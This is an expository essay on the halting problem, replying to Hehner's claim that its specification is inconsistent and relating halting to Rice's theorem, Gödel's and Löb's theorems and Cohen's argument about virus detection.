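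But the reasoning about *toobig* shows only that it prints "too big" if the body of *binexp* does what its comment describes, which many possible bodies do. No possible body of *halts* does what its comment describes, so the same reasoning proves both that *twist* halts and that it doesn't. In the same way, we could prove that a number above 5 and below 3 is both even and odd.

Both sides therefore agree that no Pascal body for *halts* can be right about every Pascal program that calls it. Hehner has good reason to call the demand for such a body inconsistent, but he mistakes that demand for the definition of the halting function. The definition does not require that the programs it covers be able to call the function.

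### Functions that a language cannot name

Hehner's version with specifications needs a separate answer, because a specification doesn't need a body. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010) point out in *Halting Still Standing* that Hehner defines d by an equation that mentions d, and assumes without saying so that the equation has a solution.

One of Hehner's own examples shows why this matters. He imagines a function that is true for 0 and false for 1, such as "is even", and defines a number D:

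D = 1 if D is even, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a number D is 1 if D is even and 0 if D is odd. Then D can't be 1, which is odd, or 0, which is even. Hehner parodies the halting proof by copying its wording to reach the absurd conclusion that no program can test whether a number is even. But the contradiction arises only because no such number D exists, and nothing is wrong with "is even".

Programs are different because the equation for *twist* describes a text, which exists once *halts* has a body. A programming language then gives every recursive procedure some behaviour, even if it is to run forever, but nothing similar guarantees that the equation for D has a solution.

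*Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms* (Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, 2012) gives a more general answer. It considers any system in which texts name functions, including functions that are undefined for some inputs and names that don't describe how to calculate anything. The theorem covers properties of a function's value at a given input, such as whether it has a value there. If some named functions have the property at some input and others lack it, then no function named in the system can recognise the property for all names and inputs.

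For the property of having a value, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose r names a function that always answers, and is meant to say whether the function named n has a value at x.
2. Define a new function f. For input x, f has no value if r answers "yes" about the pair (x, x), and has the value 0 otherwise.
3. If the system can form pairs, apply named functions and express "if", then f also has a name. Call it c.
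4. If r answers "yes" about (c, c), then f has no value at c. If r gives any other answer, then f has the value 0 at c. So r is wrong about (c, c).

Nothing in the proof concerns computation. Huizing and colleagues apply it to a specification language in which each text states a relation between an input x and an output y. The text specifies a function that returns y if exactly one y fits x, and otherwise has no value. For example, the function specified by "y followed by y is x" returns "ho" for "hoho" and has no value for "abc".

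This language can define halting for a universal programming language. A program halts if there is a finite sequence of states that starts with its input, follows its instructions and ends in a stop. But the language can't define the function that determines whether each of its own specifications has a value at a given input. That function still exists, because each specification either has a value at a given input or doesn't. Similarly, Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

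Hehner's h is a function of this kind. It isn't a specification, so d, which contains it, isn't one either. The theorem doesn't settle everything about Hehner's notation, because a single specification there can fit several functions, while each text in the language of Huizing and colleagues corresponds to exactly one. But it does explain how a contradiction can appear without any computer even though the function is well defined.

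### Questions that depend on who answers

Hehner's narrower claim rests on a distinction introduced in *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (Hehner, 2018). A specification is *objective* if it requires the same behaviour from everyone, as "What is the square of 7?" does. It is *subjective* if the required behaviour depends on who carries it out, as with "What is your name?" "Subjective" doesn't mean a matter of opinion here, since a person's name is a fact.

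Hehner's main example is the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?", where only "yes" and "no" count as answers. If Carol says "yes", she is claiming that "no" would be correct, so "yes" is wrong. If she says "no", she is denying that her own answer is correct. Carol can't answer correctly either way, so Dave can correctly answer "no". Hehner calls the specification inconsistent for Carol and consistent for everyone else. Replacing "Carol" with "anyone" makes it inconsistent for everyone.

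Hehner suggests that halting works in the same way. Asking a Pascal program to decide halting for all Pascal programs is like asking Carol. A Python program that decides halting for Pascal programs might be like Dave, because Pascal programs can't call Python programs, so no Pascal procedure could call the Python program to predict its own behaviour and then do the opposite. He also suggests that if two identical computers had no connection between them, a Pascal program on one might decide halting for every program on the other, but stop being correct once somebody copied it across. Hehner admits that this is counter-intuitive, and that he favours it only for "the weak reason" that he sees no inconsistency in it.

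His definition of "subjective" combines two different situations. The correct answer to "What is your name?" depends on who is asked, but the correct answer to the question about Carol is "no" whoever is asked, even though Carol can't give it. Halting can only be like the question about Carol, because a finished Pascal program either halts or doesn't, whichever language the judge uses.

Even this comparison is imperfect. Carol's "no" amounts to the liar sentence "this answer is not correct", but if a Pascal function returns "no" about its own *twist*, *twist* stops and the answer is simply wrong.

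Hehner is right that an outside decider can succeed where an inside one fails. For each of the four versions of *twist* built from candidate deciders, another candidate gives the correct answer. But his suggestion requires a single outside decider that gives the correct answer for every Pascal program.

### When an outside language helps

Some languages do need an outside judge. Huizing and colleagues compare three small languages:

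| Language | What it contains | Can a program in the same language decide halting? | Can a program in L3 decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | assignments, "if" and sequences of statements | yes | yes |
| L2 | everything in L1, plus a statement *div* that never ends | no | yes |
| L3 | everything in L1, plus "while" loops | no | no |

Every program in L1 halts, so a decider for L1 can always print "YES". Some L2 programs halt and others don't. No L2 program decides halting for L2, because a programmer could copy the supposed decider into a larger L2 program, run it on that program's own text, and execute *div* if the answer is "YES" and halt otherwise, so either answer would be wrong.

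An L3 program can decide halting for L2 by editing the program under test. Consider this L2 program:

```
if (input = "a") div; else output = "b";
```

It runs forever on "a" and halts on everything else. The L3 program replaces *div* with a note that the program would have got stuck:

```
v = "YES";
if (input = "a") v = "NO"; else output = "b";
output = v;
```

The edited program belongs to L1, so it always halts. The L3 program simulates it and returns the final value of *v*, which is "NO" for the input "a" and "YES" for any other input.

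The contrary program can't defeat this decider, because it would have to contain the decider, which L2 can't express. An L2 program has no loops, so it executes each of its statements at most once and can't simulate programs much longer than itself.

In *Autosolvability of Halting Problem Instances for Instruction Sequences*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2009) study the same issue using very simple programs that work on a tape. They ask when a program can solve the halting problem for a class that includes itself. If the programs can duplicate their input, no program in the class can do this, because another program could use the copy to apply the supposed solution to itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If duplication is the only tape operation available, halting is still decidable for the class, but only by a program outside it. Duplication always succeeds, so it never affects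 which instruction comes next. The outside program can therefore replace each duplication with a jump to the instruction that would run next, and check whether the resulting program halts.

They also describe a class of programs whose halting problem can be decided by a program in the class. The only tape operation in this class is a halting test, which is computable and erases the tape after producing its result. A three-instruction program that runs the test and reports the result decides halting for every program in the class, including itself. A contrary program would need to turn its one input into a program and a copy of that program, which programs in this class cannot do.

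These results support Hehner on one point. A proof that no program in a language can decide a question for all programs in that language does not, on its own, show that the question is undecidable. For that, we also need to know that programs in the language can run any decision procedure, whatever language it is written in. Pascal programs can run a procedure written in Python by using an interpreter, but L2 programs can't run one written in L3.

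### Translating a Python decider into Pascal

We can now test Hehner's suggestion directly:

1. Suppose a Python program *haltsPy* decides halting for every Pascal program that needs no input.
2. Write a Python interpreter in Pascal and use it to run *haltsPy*. Call the resulting Pascal function *halts*. For any text, it returns the same answer as *haltsPy*.
3. Write *twist* in Pascal using this *halts*, and give its full text to *haltsPy*.
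4. Inside *twist*, *halts* returns the same answer as *haltsPy*, and *twist* does the opposite.
5. So *haltsPy* is wrong about *twist*.

*Twist* never calls the Python program. It only runs a copy, which is enough because the copy gives the same answer.

Hehner replies that translation may not preserve both a program's behaviour and the specification it satisfies. His example is the question "Is the program answering this question a Pascal program?" A Python program can answer it correctly by printing "no". A Pascal translation that also prints "no" keeps the behaviour but gives the wrong answer. One that examines its own text and prints "yes" gives the right answer but changes the behaviour. Similarly, Hehner suggests, *haltsPy* might correctly report that *twist* stops, while its Pascal translation incorrectly reports that *twist* runs forever, and this incorrect report would be the reason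 *twist* stops.

The example about Pascal programs is sound, but it doesn't refute the argument against *haltsPy*. That argument assumes only that the translation gives the same answer as the original for the same text, not that it satisfies the specification. In Hehner's scenario, *haltsPy* and *halts* give different answers about *twist*, so the translation has changed the behaviour.

Hehner thinks every translation could be forced to do so if a program's result depends on the language it is written in. He treats the language as a kind of hidden input, so that p(Python, x) may differ from p(Pascal, x). But the interpreter can supply this input. If *haltsPy* checks which language it is written in, the interpreter can return "Python". If *haltsPy* reads its own text, the interpreter can give it the Python text. *haltsPy* then follows the same steps as before and returns the same answer.

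Using two computers does not help either. A program that returns different answers on different machines must be reading something that differs between them, such as a clock or a list of installed procedures. Anyone who copies the program to the other machine can copy this information too, and the answers will then agree.

Hehner also complains that computer scientists assign blame inconsistently. When a mathematical halting function and an oracle that lets Pascal programs consult it lead to a contradiction, they reject the oracle and keep the function. When a Python decider and its translation lead to the same contradiction, they reject the decider and keep the translation. But in both cases they reject the item that nobody had shown to exist. We can define the halting function by counting steps, but we have no reason to think that the programs it describes could consult it. Similarly, we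 know the translation is possible because we can write interpreters, but nobody has written a Python decider.

### Turing's machines and the sequence β

Turing's 1936 argument relies on a machine that has to copy its own output, not on a procedure that reverses a prediction. Hehner's 2020 paper reprints Turing's key paragraph and explains "circle-free" as "terminating", although a circle-free machine prints digits forever. Hehner's 2013 paper explains the term correctly.

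Turing's paper also describes a sequence of digits called β. Suppose we list, in a fixed order, the machines that print an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and let M(n) be the sequence that the nth machine prints. The nth digit of β is 0 if the nth digit of M(n) is 1, and 1 if that digit is 0. So β has a definite digit in every position, but no machine prints it, because it differs from every M(n) at position n.

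Stoddart accepts β as a real example of a consistent specification that no program can compute, which makes his position on halting hard to maintain. The definition of β depends on which machines print forever, so each machine must definitely either print forever or not. For any program p, we can build a machine that simulates p and prints a 0 after each step for as long as p keeps running. This machine prints forever exactly when p never halts. So if every machine definitely either prints forever or doesn't, every program definitely either halts or doesn't.

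β also provides a proof that doesn't rely on *twist*. Suppose a program could recognise the machines that print forever. It could find the nth one, run it until the nth digit appeared, and print the opposite digit. It would then be printing β, which no machine can do. So no program recognises these machines. Like the proof with *twist*, this one needs a correct verdict on a program that consults the judge. The program that prints β uses the recogniser and is itself one of the machines that the recogniser has to classify. If the recogniser wrongly rejected it, the program would skip itself in the list, and no contradiction would follow. But the definition of β doesn't mention a recogniser, so the contradiction counts against the recogniser and not against β.

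*The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) cites Jack Copeland's 2004 observation that Davis's 1958 book, which named the halting problem, was apparently also the first to state it. Stoddart notes that Davis himself credited Turing. Stoddart identifies a 1967 textbook by Marvin Minsky as the source of the version in which a program tests whether it will halt and then does the opposite, but Strachey's letter and Kleene's 1952 book are earlier.

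### Hilbert's tenth problem

In *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, Brossard (2026) claims to remove self-reference altogether from the proof that halting is undecidable. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no program can do this. Brossard derives the undecidability of halting from that result and checks the derivation with the proof assistant Rocq.

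Given an equation, we can write a program that tries every combination of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if it finds a solution. For x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0, the program halts at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0. For x² + 1 = 0, it runs forever. A decider for halting would determine which equations have solutions, so no such decider exists.

Brossard's full construction covers every property in Rice's theorem by using two search programs for each equation. If they find a solution, one starts to behave like a program that has the property, and the other like a program that lacks it. If there is no solution, both run forever. A decider for the property would give different answers about the two programs when a solution exists and the same answer when none does, so subtracting one answer from the other would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

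These search programs never refer to themselves, but the proof relies on the earlier result about equations, which in turn relies on the halting problem. By Matiyasevich's theorem, for each program e there is an equation that has a solution exactly when e halts on its own text. No program can decide which programs halt on their own text, so no program can decide which equations have solutions. The formal version that Brossard imports into Rocq also starts from halting. The self-reference is now in the result about equations, and the derivation as a whole goes from halting to equations and back to halting.

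The usual proof doesn't need excluded middle, since a decider always returns "yes" or "no", and each answer leads to a contradiction. Brossard also avoids this proof on the grounds that it uses excluded middle to assume that the contrary program either halts or doesn't. But Brossard remarks that the undecidability of halting on one's own text has a proof without excluded middle.

In 2013 Hehner suggested that when a proof derives the undecidability of another problem from halting, it may instead show that the other problem's specification is also inconsistent. Hilbert's tenth problem would then have an inconsistent specification. But an equation such as x² + 1 = 0 either has an integer solution or doesn't, regardless of what any procedure predicts.

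Equations also rule out the Python decider without relying on a disputed translation:

1. Suppose a Python program decides halting for all Pascal programs. For any equation, we can write a Pascal program that searches for a solution and ask the Python program whether it halts. So a Python program can determine which equations have solutions.
2. The question "does this equation have a solution?" doesn't mention any program or language, so it is objective in Hehner's sense. He accepts that translation preserves both behaviour and specification in such cases. So a Pascal program can also determine which equations have solutions.
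3. Matiyasevich's construction turns any Pascal program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. So a Pascal program can decide halting for all Pascal programs.

Hehner agrees that no Pascal program can decide halting for all Pascal programs. By his own principles, then, no Python program can either.

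## Replacing truth with proof: procedures that search for proofs about themselves

Nobody can write the test that *twist* is supposed to call, but a program can check line by line whether a text is a valid proof in a given theory. A programmer can therefore finish writing a procedure that searches for a theory's proofs about the procedure itself, and the finished procedure has one definite behaviour.

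*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise each one by its form. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

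PA is about numbers, but numbers can encode the runs of programs. In PA, "p halts" becomes "some number encodes a complete run of p". If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, because the run is finite and PA can check every step by calculation. A program that runs forever has no complete run to check, so PA may be unable to prove that it never halts.

### A program that searches for a proof that it never halts

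The first program goes through all the proofs of PA, shortest first:

```
def contra():
    for proof in all_proofs():
        if proves(proof, "contra never halts"):
            return
```

The words in quotation marks stand for a long sentence of arithmetic that contains the code number of the whole program. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain such a sentence about itself.

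PA is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. We can now work out what *contra* does:

1. Suppose *contra* halts. It can only do so after finding a PA proof of "contra never halts", so PA proves that sentence.
2. PA also proves "contra halts", because PA proves this of every program that halts.
3. So PA is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if PA is consistent, *contra* never halts.
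5. If PA proved "contra never halts", the search would eventually reach the proof and *contra* would halt. Step 4 rules this out. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "contra never halts", although the sentence is true.

Steps 1 to 4 can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then contra never halts". If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove "contra never halts", which step 5 rules out. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* for PA.

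If PA is consistent, "contra halts" is false, but consistency alone does not rule out a proof of it in PA, because a consistent theory can prove false sentences. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic, adds to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, because PA cannot refute the new axiom. A version of *contra* can be built to search the enlarged theory's proofs. The theory proves that it is inconsistent, and hence that it proves every sentence, including "this version never halts". So it proves that this version will find such a proof and halt, although this version actually runs forever.

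To show that PA does not prove "contra halts", we need a stronger assumption than consistency, namely that whenever PA proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Logicians call this *1-consistency* or Σ₁-soundness, the term Higuchi uses. It follows if PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, as almost everyone believes.

J. Barkley Rosser avoided the stronger assumption in 1936. In program form, his idea is to search for both kinds of proof. Let *rosser* halt if it first finds a proof that *rosser* never halts, and loop forever if it first finds a proof that *rosser* halts. Suppose PA is consistent. If PA proved "*rosser* never halts", *rosser* would find the proof and halt, so PA would also prove "*rosser* halts". If PA proved "*rosser* halts", *rosser* would find that proof and enter its loop. PA would then prove that *rosser* had entered the loop, and so would also prove "*rosser*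 never halts". PA therefore proves neither sentence.

*Rosser* is *twist* with a search for proofs in place of *halts*. The search never returns an answer for *Rosser* to reverse, so *Rosser* runs forever, like the *twist* built from the candidate that simulates programs without a limit.

### Gödel's sentence

Let G be the sentence "contra never halts". Since *contra* halts exactly when PA proves G, PA proves

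G ↔ PA does not prove G

Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "is not provable in PA" produces a sentence of the same kind, called the *Gödel sentence* of PA. Steps 1 to 5 are a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 argument.

*Gödel's first incompleteness theorem*, with Rosser's improvement, covers any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Every such theory has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives an example of why the arithmetic is essential. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning it proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

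G is unprovable in PA, but a theory that adds G as an axiom proves it in one line. The enlarged theory, however, has its own version of *contra*, with its own unprovable sentence, just as every candidate decider has its own *twist*.

Gödel expected readers to suspect a vicious circle. He explained in a footnote that his sentence "involves no faulty circularity", because it describes a formula by its place in a list and a substitution, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be the sentence itself. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, shows that a more direct method would not be circular either. His informal example gives the name "Jack" to the string of marks "Jack is short". The string exists before anyone interprets it, so we can name it, and once we do, it is about itself.

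Kripke's formal version adds names to the theory:

1. List all the formulas with one free variable, A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on.
2. For each formula Aᵢ(x), add a new name aᵢ and an axiom stating that aᵢ is the code number of Aᵢ(aᵢ).
3. Choose the Aᵢ(x) that means "x is not provable in the enlarged theory". Then Aᵢ(aᵢ) refers to itself by name and is a Gödel sentence.
4. Replace each new name with the number it stands for. Every proof in the enlarged theory becomes a proof in the original one, so the result also holds for the original theory.

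The code for *contra* uses the same shortcut when it refers to *contra* by name, and the recursion theorem is the longer route.

### Why no contradiction follows

The liar argument reaches a contradiction because truth obeys both release and capture. If L is not true, then L is true by capture, because L states that it is not true. The same reasoning does not produce a contradiction for G. If PA does not prove G, then G is true, but we cannot conclude that PA proves G, because no principle guarantees that PA proves every truth.

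For provability, capture holds only in a weaker form that requires a proof of A, not just the truth of A. If PA proves A, then PA also proves "PA proves A", because PA can check the finite proof.

Weakening capture does not by itself prevent paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the *paradox of the knower*, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone". Suppose the sentence is not true. Then somebody knows it, and whatever people know is true, so it is true. We have proved the sentence, so we know it, which makes it false. The argument needs only release and the rule that we know what we have proved, not the stronger assumption that people know every truth.

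PA avoids this argument because it cannot prove release for G, the statement "if PA proves G, then G". PA already proves that if G is false, then PA proves G. If PA also proved release for G, it would prove G and be inconsistent.

Someone who believes that PA proves only true sentences accepts release for every sentence. This belief goes beyond what PA can prove, and it lets them conclude that G is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes this as seeing the truth of G from "outside" the theory.

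### A program that searches for a proof that it halts

The second program differs from *contra* only in the sentence it looks for:

```
def pro():
    for proof in all_proofs():
        if proves(proof, "pro halts"):
            return
```

At first, it seems that *pro* could either halt or run forever without contradiction, just as the truth-teller could be either true or false. If PA proves "pro halts", *pro* finds the proof and halts, so the sentence is true. If PA has no such proof, *pro* runs forever and the sentence is false.

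Let H be the sentence "pro halts". PA proves that H is true exactly when PA proves H. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or independent. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), suggest that he didn't mention a third possibility, that the theory refutes the sentence, because he had already ruled it out. If PA refuted H, it would prove that *pro* never halts and hence that PA has no proof of H. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency.

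Martin Löb answered the question in 1955. *Löb's theorem* for PA states:

If PA proves "if PA proves A, then A", then PA proves A.

So PA can prove release only for the sentences it already proves. PA can prove release for H, because if PA has a proof of H, then *pro* finds it and halts. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H, so *pro* finds a proof and halts.

The proof of the theorem is easier to follow with a second program. *Explaining Löb's theorem using Turing machines* introduces one that halts if it finds a proof of "if this program halts, then pro halts". Call it *helper*, and call the sentence it looks for S. (The original explanation uses set theory instead of PA, but the argument is the same.)

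1. Suppose *helper* halts. Then it has found a PA proof of S.
2. PA also proves "helper halts", because *helper* has halted.
3. From S and "helper halts", PA proves "pro halts". So *pro* finds a proof and halts.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if *helper* halts, then *pro* halts. They use only elementary facts about programs and proofs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves S.
5. So *helper* finds a proof of S and halts.
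6. By steps 1 to 3, *pro* halts.

The same argument works for any sentence A for which PA can prove release. Write □A for "PA proves A":

| Program version | General version |
|---|---|
| S says that if *helper* halts, *pro* halts | S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma |
| If *helper* halts, PA proves "pro halts" | □S → □A |
| So if *helper* halts, *pro* halts | □S → A, because we assumed □A → A |
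| PA proves S | S |
| *helper* halts | □S |
| *pro* halts | A |

PA proves every line in the right-hand column, including the last, which is A. The second line relies on three facts about provability:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- PA proves that if □A, then □□A.

The third fact takes the most work to prove, because PA must prove the first fact about itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages.

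Löb's argument resembles Curry's proof that Santa Claus exists, with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's argument would prove any statement S, because "if S is true, then S" holds for every S. Löb's argument proves S only if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S".

*Pro* halts even if PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including H. In practice nobody will see it halt, since a full formal proof of H would be very long, and checking all the shorter texts first would take far longer than the universe has existed.

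### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also try to predict its own behaviour by simulating itself:

```
def echo():
    simulate("echo")
```

*Echo* halts if its simulation of *echo* halts. Its equation is therefore h = h, like that of the truth-teller and *straight*, and it seems *echo* could either halt or run forever.

*echo* runs forever. Suppose it halted after n steps. Before halting, it would have to simulate a complete run of *echo*, which also takes n steps. Simulating n steps takes at least n steps, and starting the simulation takes at least one more, so *echo* would need more than n steps, which contradicts the assumption.

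*Pro* and *echo* behave differently because a proof about a run need not contain the run. The proof of H shows that *pro* will halt, but it doesn't go through *pro*'s steps one by one, and it is far shorter than a record of the search that finds it. *Echo* accepts only a completed copy of its own run, which it can never have before it finishes.

### One answer instead of none or two

Changing "true" to "provable in PA" changes the number of answers in both cases:

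| What the sentence says about itself | "True" | "Provable in PA" |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the property | liar: no answer | *contra* runs forever, and G is true but unprovable (if PA is consistent) |
| It has the property | truth-teller: two answers | *pro* halts, and H is true and provable |

Each finished program has a single answer because it either halts or doesn't, and the answers also don't depend on how we build the self-reference. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach, 2021) gives a lemma that makes this precise for H. If PA proves that each of two sentences is equivalent to its own provability, then PA proves that the two sentences are equivalent to each other. Similarly, PA proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so all of PA's Gödel sentences are equivalent.

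The lemma requires a definition of provability that satisfies the three facts used in the proof of Löb's theorem. In 1953, before Löb's answer, Georg Kreisel replied to Henkin that the result depends on which formula expresses provability. One of Henkin's own examples, which Kreisel mentioned in a footnote, illustrates this dependence. In program form, *picky* searches for a proof of "picky halts" but ignores any proof of that sentence. It therefore never halts, and PA can prove this.

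If PA is consistent, it has no proof of "picky halts", so the search skips no actual proofs and accepts exactly the same sentences as an ordinary search. Yet PA refutes "picky halts" and proves "pro halts".

Henkin objected in a 1954 review that such a formula doesn't express provability, even though it picks out the right sentences. Löb's theorem explains why the difference matters. PA cannot prove that the two searches accept the same sentences, because it would then have to prove that it has no proof of "picky halts". Since PA refutes "picky halts", this would amount to proving its own consistency. Two tests for provability can therefore accept exactly the same sentences and still give different results when a procedure applies them to itself.

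### Hehner's reading of Gödel

Hehner treats provability in the same way as halting. He defines a function B that is true of a text if the text represents a provable expression, and false otherwise. He then considers two texts:

G = "B(G) = false"
H = "B(H) = true"

He concludes that B's specification is overdetermined for G, because neither value is right, and underdetermined for H, because both values are. If he is right, provability would have the same two faults he finds in halting.

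For G, Hehner considers two cases. If B(G) is true, the claim in G is false. A consistent logic proves nothing false, so G can't be provable and B(G) should have been false. If B(G) is false, the claim in G is true. Hehner assumes here that the logic is complete, so it proves every truth, including G, and B(G) should have been true.

The second half depends on completeness, which isn't part of the specification of B. Without it, "false" is the right value for B(G), because G is unprovable and nothing requires a proof of it. Hehner gives Gödel's conclusion as "either inconsistent or incomplete", which allows this answer, yet he then lists the Gödel sentence with the liar as an example of inconsistency. The specification of B conflicts with the assumption that the logic is complete, much as the definition of the halting function conflicts with the assumption that some program computes it.

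The first half also wrongly assumes that a consistent theory proves only true sentences. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but proves a false sentence. The conclusion about G is still correct, because a proof of G would produce a contradiction by the same steps as for *contra*.

For H, Hehner substitutes the supposed value of B(H) into the sentence. If B(H) is true, H becomes "true = true", which is provable. If B(H) is false, H becomes "false = true", which isn't. So either value seems consistent.

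Substitution of this kind works for truth, because replacing part of a sentence with something of the same truth value doesn't change whether the whole sentence is true. The replacement can, however, change whether the sentence is provable. "0 = 0" and "contra never halts" are both true if PA is consistent, but PA proves only the first. B(H) is true if the axioms prove the original sentence H, and Löb's theorem shows that they do, so the second apparent solution is wrong. This argument assumes a normal definition of provability, but even the unusual definition behind *picky* allows only one answer.

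Hehner also thinks Gödel "needn't have gone to so much trouble" over coding sentences as numbers, because the argument needs B for only one sentence. His shorter version gives B no parameter and concludes that any logic able to define B is inconsistent or incomplete. But the hard part is showing that arithmetic can define B. Even for one sentence, the definition has to mean "some list of formulas is a proof of this sentence", and arithmetic can express that only if numbers can stand for formulas and lists of formulas.

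### What arithmetic can define

A formula of arithmetic defines a property of sentences if it is true of exactly the code numbers of the sentences with that property. The formula "some number encodes a PA proof of the sentence with code number x" defines provability in PA. By *Tarski's undefinability theorem*, no formula of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic. If one did, the diagonal lemma would produce a liar sentence in arithmetic, which would lead to the same contradiction as a formula that satisfies the T-schema.

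Replacing truth with provability in the same construction produces G instead of a contradiction. Similarly, *contra* searches for a proof of "I never halt". If it tested whether that sentence is true instead, it would be *twist* again, and it would need a test that nobody can write.

Tarski's theorem also gives a quick proof of incompleteness. The set of sentences provable in PA is definable in arithmetic, but the set of true sentences is not, so the two sets differ. If PA proves only truths, some truths must be unprovable in PA. This argument doesn't identify any of them, whereas *contra* supplies one.

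According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel reached his theorem by replacing truth with proof. In 1930 he was trying to prove the consistency of a theory stronger than arithmetic when he ran into the liar and similar paradoxes, and he concluded that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic. Some philosophers around him in Vienna considered the notion of truth suspicious or even meaningless, so he reworked his proof to avoid it.

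Löb's theorem also gives a version of Tarski's theorem. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that if PA could prove the T-schema for some formula, that formula would satisfy the three facts about provability, as well as release for every sentence. By Löb's argument, PA would then prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its sentences, such as those that begin with "there is a number" and alternate between "there is" and "for every" at most a fixed number of times. The liar sentence for such a definition begins with "for every number", so it falls outside the class and the T-schema for that class doesn't apply to it. An oracle that only has to be right about programs that don't call it avoids *twist* in the same way.

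The truth-teller for a limited class of sentences can itself belong to that class, in which case it has a definite truth value. But its status is less stable than H's. Halbach and Visser note that whether the theory proves it, refutes it or does neither depends on details such as how we assign code numbers to sentences.

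## Telling a paradox from a question that has an answer nobody can prove or compute

Gödel's sentence and the liar sentence have nearly the same form, but Gödel's sentence has a right answer and the liar doesn't. The wording of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to what is wrong with it. Four tests work better:

1. Is it one question or an infinite family? "Does *go* halt?" is one question. "Does program p halt?", asked about every p, is an infinite family. Only a family can be undecidable. For a family, we ask whether one program can answer every member, and then apply the other tests to the members we care about.
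2. Does the answer change what the question is about? Suppose the answer is "yes", then suppose it is "no", and check whether the facts that settle the question stay the same. If they do, exactly one answer is right, and we can skip the third test.
3. Does some answer satisfy it? If the answer feeds back into the question, we write down the equations and count their solutions.
4. Does the theory in use prove that answer? This test only makes sense if exactly one answer is right.

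| Outcome | What the tests find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | the answer feeds back, and no answer fits | the word missing from *twist* |
| Underdetermined | the answer feeds back, and several answers fit | the prediction about *straight*, before anyone writes *halts* |
| Settled | one answer is right, and the theory proves it | does *go* halt? |
| Open | one answer is right, but nobody has proved it or shown that the theory can't | does *antihydra* (below) halt? |
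| Independent | one answer is right, and the theory neither proves nor refutes it | does a search for contradictions in PA halt? |
| Undecidable as a family | each question has one right answer, but no program gives them all | does p halt, for every p? |

Assuming either answer to a paradox produces a contradiction, but if a question is independent of a theory, we can add either answer as an axiom and the theory stays consistent.

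With *twist*, the second test finds feedback only until somebody writes a body for *halts*.

### Why a single halting question always has a decider

Take any finished program p that needs no input. One of these two programs is a decider for the question "does p halt?":

```
def yes():
    print("yes")

def no():
    print("no")
```

A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either the program that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is correct. A correct program only has to exist, and nobody has to know which one it is. The same goes for any finite list of questions. If we ask a yes-or-no question about each of a thousand programs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of answers, and a program that stores the right table decides all thousand.

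The first version of *twist* also offers a choice between two constants, but both are wrong because the constant becomes part of the procedure and changes what it does. *Yes* and *no* are separate programs that do not change p. If we fill the blank in *twist* with *true*, *no* gives the correct answer about it.

Even an infinite family of yes-or-no questions can have a decider, a program that answers them all correctly, that nobody can identify. One example is the family of questions about whether the digits of pi contain n sevens in a row, with one question for each n. If runs of every length occur, the answer is always "yes". Otherwise the longest run has some length k, and the answer is "yes" up to k and "no" after that. For each possibility there is a simple program that gives those answers, and one of these programs is correct for every n.

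### Cohen's virus argument

A common mistake is to move from "no program is right about all programs" to "nobody can judge this program". Computer viruses provide a well-known example. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who did some of the first research on viruses, argued that no program can detect all of them. A virus, for Cohen, is a program that can put a copy of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. Suppose that *is_virus* is always right, and consider this procedure:

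```
def contrary():
    if not is_virus("contrary"):
        infect_other_programs()
```

The program *contrary* infects nothing if the detector returns "virus" and spreads if the detector returns "not a virus", so the detector is wrong either way. This is the same argument as for *twist*, with infection in place of halting, and Cohen's conclusion is correct.

Each detector has its own *contrary*, so it doesn't follow that some virus escapes every detector. If a detector always returns "not a virus", the *contrary* built from it spreads, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will, and a second detector can flag it. If a detector never returns an answer about its *contrary*, that *contrary* never infects anything and is harmless.

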